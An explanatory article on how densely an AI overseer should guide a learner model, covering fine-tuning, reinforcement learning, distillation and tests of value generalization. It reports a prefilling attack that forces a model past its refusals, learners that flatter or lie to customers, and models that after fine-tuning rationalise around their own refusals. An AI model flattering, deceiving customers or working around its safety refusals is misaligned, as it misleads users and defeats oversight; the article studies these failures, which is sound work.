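# How Much Guidance an AI Overseer Should Give a Learner Model

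## What guidance is and how its amount is measured

In AI training, guidance is any signal from a teacher that shows a learner what to do or how well it has done. The teacher can be a person, a program that checks answers, or another AI system, which is called an overseer. Overseers are useful because one training run can produce millions of attempts, far more than human graders could read.

Suppose a developer wants a shop's assistant model to be honest with customers and has an overseer teach it. The overseer can write out the right replies word for word, for example in a hundred conversations where the assistant admits that a kettle leaks. The learner may then admit faults in kettles but hide faults in insurance policies. Or the overseer can let the learner talk to customers and score each conversation by how satisfied the customer was at the end. The learner may then learn to please customers,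 which honesty sometimes does but flattery often does better.

An overseer that dictates every step may produce a learner that only copies, and one that only scores results may produce a learner with the wrong aims. With a skill such as arithmetic, a test on new problems quickly exposes either failure. These failures are harder to detect when teaching values, because both learners behave well as long as the situations resemble the training data.

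### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the model is a policy, usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

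Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a body of text, tens of trillions of tokens for today's leading models. Some developers then add midtraining, a further round of training on documents about a chosen subject. Post-training comes last and shapes how the model behaves. Most of the guidance an overseer can give comes at this stage.

In supervised fine-tuning, the learner trains on demonstrations. Each one pairs a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$, and training raises the probability of every token in that answer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the quantity that training minimises as

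$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. In reinforcement learning the learner writes its own answer, and a person, program or overseer gives that answer a score $R(y)$. The parameters then move in the direction

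$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\right]$$

which makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The two formulas are closer than they look. They differ in who wrote $y$, and in the weight each token gets. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of the demonstration a weight of one. Reinforcement learning multiplies every token by the same score, so the sound first half of a failed proof fares no better than the blunder that sank it.

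Distillation trains a learner to match a teacher model. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the learner treats them as demonstrations. A richer form passes on the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position. Training is on-policy when the learner trains on its own attempts and off-policy when it trains on someone else's. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of an answer that the learner wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, with only the final result to learn from. It compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice rarely reaches.

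### Five quantities behind "how much"

Educators had already faced the same choice. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on computer tutors for school subjects, called it the assistance dilemma. They asked how a learning environment should balance giving and withholding information so that students learn as much as possible. Their Cognitive Tutors could respond to each step, answer common errors with specific messages and offer hints on request. Students may never do the thinking themselves if they get too much of this help, or may make no progress if they get too little.

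LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* places the question of how much guidance to give at the centre of the "education wars" between direct instruction and discovery learning. It holds that picking a side will not settle the question, and that researchers have to specify the dimensions of assistance, then find the best level on each for a given goal and state of knowledge. That is good advice for machine training too, where "how much guidance" conflates at least five quantities.

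| Quantity | What varies | Example of one setting | Example of the opposite setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | How much of each attempt gets a teaching signal | Reinforcement learning from a pass/fail score: one signal per answer | Supervised fine-tuning: one signal per token |
| Budget | How often the overseer may intervene over the whole run | Action advising: a small, fixed number of tips | Distillation with the teacher on call for every attempt |
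| Timing | When guidance comes and when it stops | Reinforcement learning with early hints that the overseer later removes | Distillation from one teacher, from the first step to the last |
| Explicitness | Whether the signal gives an action, a rule or a reason | Fine-tuning on bare answers (action) | Midtraining on documents that state a rule and argue for it (rule and reason) |
| Whose attempts | Who wrote the text that the teacher's signal covers | Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers (off-policy) | Reinforcement learning on the learner's answers (on-policy) |

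Density is separate from budget. An overseer that scores every token of a hundred answers gives dense guidance on a small budget. Marking five million answers pass or fail takes a huge budget, even though the guidance is sparse. Explicitness is also separate, because an overseer could give an action, a rule or a reason once or a million times. In the shop example, "the kettle leaks, and we will refund you" is an action, "disclose known defects" is a rule, and "customers cannot choose well without the facts" is a reason.

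Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, tried to separate two of these quantities in an experiment more closely related to values than most. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on safety prompts. The teacher was a copy of the same model with a constitution, a written statement of principles, in its prompt. The learner never saw the constitution. When the teacher scored every token of the learner's own answers, the learner became better at rejecting nonsense questions from unrelated fields. When the learner instead imitated answers written by the same teacher, it did no better than before training. The comparison is fairly clean, but it used only one small model and 50 questions.

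The comparison of dense with sparse guidance is much less well controlled. Reinforcement learning also failed to improve on the untrained model, but in that run the signal came from a stronger model, which scored answers for correctness and tone. Both the density of guidance and the teacher changed, so the result cannot show which mattered.

The best amount of guidance may also depend on the learner. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* that sparse scores are most useful for models that can explore and discover better behaviour, while dense teaching is most useful for compressing that behaviour into a smaller model. They study skill, in settings where labelled data that a program can check is scarce.

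### Counting the bits in a lesson

Density is the one quantity with an obvious unit. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens and an overseer that replies only "pass" or "fail". If the learner passes with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at $p = 0.5$. A learner that passes nine times in ten gets 0.47 bits per verdict, and one that always fails gets none. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the practical consequence for GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt: when all of them receive the same score, learning stalls. A rare success is worth more when it comes. One with a chance of one in a thousand carries about ten bits, but it comes so seldom that the average verdict is still worth about a hundredth of a bit.

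A teacher that scores every token supplies 1,000 probability distributions for the same 1,000-token answer. With a typical vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that makes 150 million numbers. Even a learner that gets only the teacher's chosen token at each position can receive up to $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17$ bits per token, or about 17,000 bits for the answer. The real amount is far smaller because a pretrained learner already predicts most of the tokens. It still grows with the length of the answer, while the verdict provides a single bit at any length.

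Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* extends the count to whole training runs. A run on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, so at one bit each, everything it learned from its scores would fit in less than 700 kilobytes.

Runs like these nevertheless produce large gains in mathematics. Morris and colleagues let training adjust only 13 numbers in a model of 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning under the same restriction reached 83%. The researchers suggest that a demonstration doesn't show which steps matter and which wording is incidental, so the learner has to absorb everything. Scores over many attempts help it distinguish them, because only the features that affect success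 vary with the score. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, similarly argues that next-token prediction provides many bits about the wrong objective, while a score provides very few about the right one.

Both arguments concern skill, where a checker can recognise a correct answer. The essay sets badly specified rewards aside in a footnote, but they are the central difficulty in teaching values. A score gives clean information about whatever it measures, so if the shop's overseer measures customer satisfaction, the learner may get no information about honesty.

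Dense guidance can train a learner on differences that don't matter. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, traced a small model's attempts at a word problem about bookshelves and found four places where the teacher's preferences differed from the learner's. Some were stylistic, such as "four" against "4" or "therefore" against "so", but standard distillation trains on all four differences alike.

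The useful measure of guidance about values is therefore how much the training data $D$ narrows down the value $V$ that the learner should acquire. This is the mutual information $I(V;D)$. It is zero if every candidate value would have produced the same data, however many bits $D$ contains.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models act as dispatchers in a fictional world and choose one of five ships for a trading run, which they could do by profit or by a charter of rules. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers and another on documents about charter-following ones. Then they fine-tuned both on 8,192 demonstrations in which choosing by profit and choosing by the charter always lead to the same ship.

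On new cases where the motives conflict, the first copy chose profit 92% of the time and the second chose the charter 90% of the time. Thousands of demonstrations, with a signal on every token, had not changed the motives set in midtraining. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, 2% of the total, with cases where profit and the charter conflict and profit wins. These were the only demonstrations that carried information about motive, and they cut the second copy's charter choices from 90% to 13%.

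### Telling a value from a copied habit

Value generalization is how the values a model acts on in training carry over to situations unlike the training data. Shallow imitation is reproducing taught behaviour in familiar cases without the ability or value that produced it in the teacher. A model that has the value and a model that only imitates it look the same in familiar cases, so to tell them apart an observer has to find or build a situation where the value and the copied pattern lead to different actions.

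*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments and who, by coincidence, all practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's reason will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned only the surface pattern will recommend family doctors. The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences by showing a model up to 40 choices by a user in which a moral value, such as avoiding harm, always appears with a trivial feature, such as formal language. The model must then predict which option the user would prefer when the pairing is swapped.

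Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the value in only 30% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Forty examples worked no better than five, as expected from the information argument, because adding examples with the same coincidence does not remove it. The 30% figure is weak evidence about training because the models only read the examples in a prompt, and their parameters never changed. The models were also predicting a stranger's choices, which shows what pattern they extrapolate but not what they would do themselves.

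Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did change the parameters. They adopt the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge, and they test models in scenarios where two values call for different acts. If a model sides with a value in a share $a$ of cases before training and $a'$ after, their measure of the change is

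$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \ \text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A rise from 40% to 70% gives $G = 0.5$, half of the possible improvement. A fall from 40% to 10% gives $-0.75$. Liu and colleagues trained four models on one value at a time and measured the effect on other values, which is a narrower test than measuring behaviour in new situations generally. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would shift the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. An overseer that chooses which values to teach by reading their definitions is therefore likely to predict the effects on other values poorly.

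Even in principle, tests by conflict can rule out only the rival explanations that the observer thought of. A learner that passes may still be following another pattern that has agreed with the value in every test so far. Asking the model is a poor substitute. In the dispatch experiment, one copy chose the charter 90% of the time and another chose it 13% of the time, yet both knew its clauses and endorsed it in conversation at about the same rates. Their choices showed the difference, most clearly when Baines and colleagues increased what a copy had to give up to obey the charter. The first copy kept obeying, while the second obeyed less and less as the sacrifice grew.

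## Why copying a teacher's demonstrations can stay shallow

### What the imitation loss rewards

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the overseer's answer. The loss for one answer is the negative log-likelihood, $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is zero only if the learner assigns probability 1 to every token.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether a kettle has any faults, and the overseer's answer starts "Great question! Yes, the lid leaks." If the learner gives "Great" and "Yes" a probability of 2% each, each token adds $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ to the loss. A token with a probability of 98% adds only 0.02. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the learner rated least likely. Here it pushes equally hard on the compliment and the admission, although only the admission has anything to do with honesty.

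Averaged over all the answers a teacher $\pi_T$ might write, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\pi_T) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The learner's average loss is the sum of the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the learner cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. A learner with the lowest possible loss therefore gives each answer as often as the teacher does.

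The loss measures only how closely the learner matches the teacher's text, so an assistant that is honest only about kettles can fit demonstrations about kettles as well as one that is honest about everything. The loss also doesn't cover what the learner does after text that the teacher would never write. If the assistant has already told a customer that the leaking kettle is perfect, no demonstration shows how to take it back.

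A small learner cannot match a large teacher everywhere. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, illustrate this with points scattered in eight clusters and a student that can model only one cluster. When the student trained on the points directly, it centred on the empty space between the clusters. When it trained on a teacher that strongly favoured one region, it produced realistic points from that region but assigned almost no probability to most of the others. The average log-likelihood of the student's points under the true distribution rose from −20.3 to −0.7, while that of the true points under the student fell from −2.6 to −42.5. Cha and Cho found the same trade-off when they distilled a language model of 360 million parameters into one of 135 million. Someone who only reads such a student's output will think well of it, because the missing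 coverage shows up only on other kinds of prompt.

### Mistakes the teacher never made

An agent's actions affect what it sees next. One mistake can therefore lead to a state that appears in no demonstration, where another mistake is more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let the learner depart from the teacher's action with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states that the teacher visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ the teacher and $\hat\pi$ the learner, then

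$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

In a run of $T$ steps, the learner has $T$ chances to slip, and one slip can spoil up to $T$ steps. With an error rate of 0.001 per step and 100 steps, about one run in ten contains a slip, which can spoil up to 100 steps. The average number of spoiled steps per run is therefore at most $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the teacher's own runs. Then it acts by itself, and the teacher labels each state it reached with the action the teacher would have taken there. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. For a learner whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

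$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. DAgger finds such a learner up to a constant that does not grow with $T$. With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is 0.1 times $u$. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. If the damage is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is back at 10.

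Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games and on handwriting recognition. In a kart race on a track without barriers, a learner that copied a human driver kept falling off, and more laps of demonstrations did not help because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that copied it got stuck whenever it ended up right beside one. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where the only input that depends on the learner's own output is the previously guessed letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

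The quadratic bound does not doom every imitator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the one language models use. They assumed that the learner can represent the teacher exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step. For a teacher that always picks the same action in a given state, the shortfall in reward is then at most of order

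$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could adopt and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear, so errors need not compound if the total reward stays within a fixed range. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse.

However, an overseer is often larger than its learner or sees text that the learner does not, so the learner may be unable to represent the overseer's behavior. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that next-token training can then pick a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the sequence length $H$. Any objective that adds up separate losses for each token has the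 same weakness.

In an example from *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a rare kind of prompt that the learner handles badly can accumulate a huge log loss over many tokens, so training fits it at the expense of common prompts. For a simple class of linear sequence models, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that reduces the error amplification factor from $H$, the sequence length, to $\sqrt{H}$. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, that is a reduction from about 1,000 to about 32 if constants are ignored. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method that returns a model from the same class can do better in general. These are worst cases, but they give a reason to expect trouble when the gap between overseer and learner is wide.

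### Early evidence that models copy style

In 2023, developers were training cheap chatbots on answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. To test this approach, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But targeted tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. Using a larger base model improved performance, while adding more imitation data barely helped. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had mistaken it for competence.

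In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar observation. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of comparisons. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with users. But the main evidence was human preference, which had also made the ChatGPT imitators look better than they were.

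Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found something similar in refusals, which are closer to values. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, with its pretrained version. On harmful requests, the two models differed mainly in the first few tokens of the answer. When the researchers forced the pretrained model to start with "I cannot fulfill", its rate of harmful answers fell from about 69% to about 5%. When they forced the safety-trained model to start with five tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to about 42%.

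Llama-2-7B-Chat had gone through reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so this result can't be attributed to imitation alone. However, Qi and colleagues used imitation to repair the problem, adding demonstrations in which the answer starts out harmful, breaks off and turns into a refusal. The success rate of the five-token attack fell below 3%. Like DAgger's training data, these demonstrations covered bad states that a well-behaved teacher would never reach by itself.

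Later work has narrowed the first two claims. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model of 14 billion parameters on 20,480 mathematics problems, with solutions that included the teacher's long reasoning. Its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 66.0%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, although the training data contained no science. Format alone probably doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data and kept only the worked summaries and answers, the competition score reached just 17.0%. The hypothesis is right that pretraining matters, since a model of 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same data.

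### Longer reasoning or better reasoning

Models can also copy the look of reasoning. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. People take longer over harder problems, and reasoning models tend to write more tokens on them. They measured how closely people's response times correlated with token counts from 14 models: the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its sibling DeepSeek-V3, six students that had imitated R1's reasoning, and six instruction-tuned models used as the students' baselines. The problems ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to everyday judgements about causes.

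| Model | Correlation of reasoning length with human response time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Their six base models | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students matched the teacher's overall spread of lengths, but were poor at using more tokens on the problems that people find hard. They were worse at this than models that had never seen R1's reasoning. They also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as their base models, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a fixed habit of verbosity. The first idiom in the paper's title is about a man who copied the elegant walk of the people of Handan so badly that he forgot his own, which fits this interpretation.

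Imitation still improved the students' accuracy on average, with the largest gain on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%. A model can reason well without finding the same problems hard as people do. The multiplier of 2.44 also comes from a line fitted to only six pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that students lengthen their reasoning regardless of a problem's difficulty. Hu and colleagues attribute the teacher's better allocation of effort to reinforcement learning, but they did not train a student of the same size that way, so model size could account for part of the difference. The study shows that students can copy how much a teacher writes without copying when it writes more. It tested skill, so it leaves open whether the same is true of values.

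### Does fine-tuning memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against imitation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks, then tested it on each with a changed rule. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

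Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new navigation rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. Versions of both tasks with images showed the same pattern. But reinforcement learning still depended on a first round of supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer in a stable format.

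In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse and then looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The commands in training were "up", "down", "left" and "right", and one of the tests replaced these words with numbers. The table gives the success rates of a Qwen model.

| Training | Original puzzles | Commands renamed as numbers | Larger board, two boxes | Numbers requested, words accepted |
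|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Bare answers, varied command names | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Answers with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Answers with reasoning, varied command names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

The last column explains the 0% in the first row. In that column, the prompt asked for numbers, but the program still accepted only the old words. The model trained on bare answers succeeded 93% of the time, so it could solve the puzzles and was ignoring the instruction. The command names had never changed during training, so reading them had never lowered its loss. The ship dispatchers who saw profit and the charter agree in every demonstration likewise had no information about which one to follow.

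Varying the names fixed the problem, but the model still failed on harder puzzles, which required demonstrations with reasoning. Demonstrations with both varied names and reasoning beat reinforcement learning in every Sokoban test. Reinforcement learning was a weak baseline, though. A second model, from the Llama family, solved only 43% of the original puzzles when trained with it. In a card game with five cards instead of four, that Llama model did better with reinforcement learning, scoring 37% against 23% with the best demonstrations.

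Training time also matters. Ren and colleagues first repeated earlier experiments with a single pass through the data and found the familiar weak transfer from mathematics to other subjects. When they continued for eight passes, performance in several other areas dipped, recovered and ended above the starting level. Repetition worked better than variety when training steps were limited. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the mathematics competition, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 48.0%.

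Quality had an even larger effect. Training on short human-written solutions to the same problems, which varied in quality, lowered the model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on reasoning traces from a simple number game raised its competition score to 41.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model carried over procedures such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end.

Another objection is that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per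 problem, and when fine-tuning used the same number, about 138,000 in all, it matched reinforcement learning on the other tasks. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers and still helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

The source of the demonstrations mattered too. The best mixture at this scale beat reinforcement learning. It took 90% of its attempts from a copy of the learner already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of scale to rare solution methods, which a small set of demonstrations tends to miss. Answer format may explain part of the original gap. After fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, the learner scored 1.1% on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. That is worse than random guessing, so the test program probably failed to read many of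 the answers.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data rather than the loss, and proposes filtering demonstrations to close the generalization gap with RL in models that handle images and text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the model with the best scores after fine-tuning is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning, and that earlier checkpoints can work better.

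### When imitation goes deeper

The imitators above all trained on much the same loss, so the loss alone cannot explain why some stayed shallow. Imitation is likely to be shallow when the demonstrations never vary something that will matter later, give answers without reasoning, or show only a flawless teacher's usual route. A learner that is too weak for the material, or stops training too early, may pick up only the length and tone of the teacher's answers. A capable learner trained by dense imitation on varied instructions, checked reasoning and a range of methods can apply a skill to problems well outside the training data.

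Imitation succeeded with help that is hard to get when teaching values. In the experiments by Lin, Ren and Hou and their colleagues, the most useful reasoning came from models trained with reinforcement learning. These models had learned good methods from sparse feedback, and the learners then copied those methods. Programs could also check the final answers in mathematics and puzzles, so the researchers could discard bad demonstrations or at least know which ones were bad. An overseer that teaches honesty has no such program to check whether a tactful answer was also candid.

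A learner may also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. Ren and colleagues gave their models harmful requests before and after the training on mathematics. The training data contained nothing harmful, yet all three models became much more willing to comply. Training on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning raised compliance far less. Rationalisations such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3% of the answers they analysed after training with reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations strengthened a general habit of working around obstacles, which the models then applied to their own refusals.

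## Scoring every token of the learner's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models, with the teacher scoring every token of the answers the learner writes. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that much of this dense signal is useless and some of it is harmful.

### The algorithm

A training step begins with the learner $\pi_\theta$ writing an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The teacher $\pi_T$ then reads the answer and computes how probable it would have made each token the learner chose. The score of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

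$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Finally, the learner's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the reinforcement learning update, except that each token has its own score $A_t$ instead of sharing one score $R(y)$. A token becomes more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the learner did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. Over many answers, the updates reduce the quantity

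$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

which is called the reverse KL divergence because the learner and the teacher have swapped places compared with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning penalises a learner for missing anything the teacher might write. The reverse divergence penalises it for writing things the teacher would not, so a small learner can do well by sticking to one of the teacher's good ways of answering. The drawback is that the teacher can only score what the learner tries. Developers therefore often start with some supervised fine-tuning, which can introduce words and methods that the learner would never have produced.

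Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether the leaking kettle has any faults, and the learner answers "None at all".

| Token | Learner's probability | Teacher's probability | Score $A_t$ | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 | Much less likely |
| at | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 | Slightly more likely |
| all | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | No change |

Nearly all of the correction falls on "None", the word that starts the lie. The words "at all" get very little, because even an honest teacher gives them high probability after "None".

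Thinking Machines gives a real example of this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but a 4-billion-parameter learner treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that started misleading phrases but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

The method uses little compute because the teacher only reads the answers, which takes far less computation than writing them. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen3 team's results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

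### A teacher that has seen the answer

A developer training its best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. Self-distillation uses the same model as both learner and teacher, but gives the teacher privileged context, such as a correct solution or an error message. The constitution in Kirkby and O'Neill's teacher prompt was privileged context of this kind.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* describes an algorithm of this kind called SDPO. The model makes an attempt and receives feedback $f$, then rereads the attempt with the feedback in its prompt. The score of each token is

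$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one example, the prompt asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote code that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its code, most tokens scored near zero and those at the mistake scored negative, although nobody had shown it a corrected version. If the only feedback is pass or fail, SDPO uses one of the model's successful attempts as context for rereading the failed ones.

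On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO ended with higher scores in biology for both models tested.

However, a teacher that already knows the answer can train the learner to express less doubt. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models trained this way wrote fewer phrases that check a result, backtrack or express doubt, even after accounting for shorter answers. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little reason to write "wait, let me check", and the learner may copy this confidence without having the solution. This could also matter for honesty, which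 includes admitting uncertainty, but the finding is about reasoning style, not values.

Self-distillation can narrow a model in other ways. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports that a model's attempts at a problem become more alike, so extra attempts help less. In *Denser ≠ Better*, SDPO sped up learning within a subject but generalised poorly beyond it. Training on further tasks with SDPO also made a model forget more of its earlier abilities than training with GRPO did. Small formatting quirks could grow because the teacher and the learner were the same model and kept reinforcing each other.

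### What the scores mark

Nearly all the experiments on whether a learner needs every score concern mathematics and code. None of them measures values.

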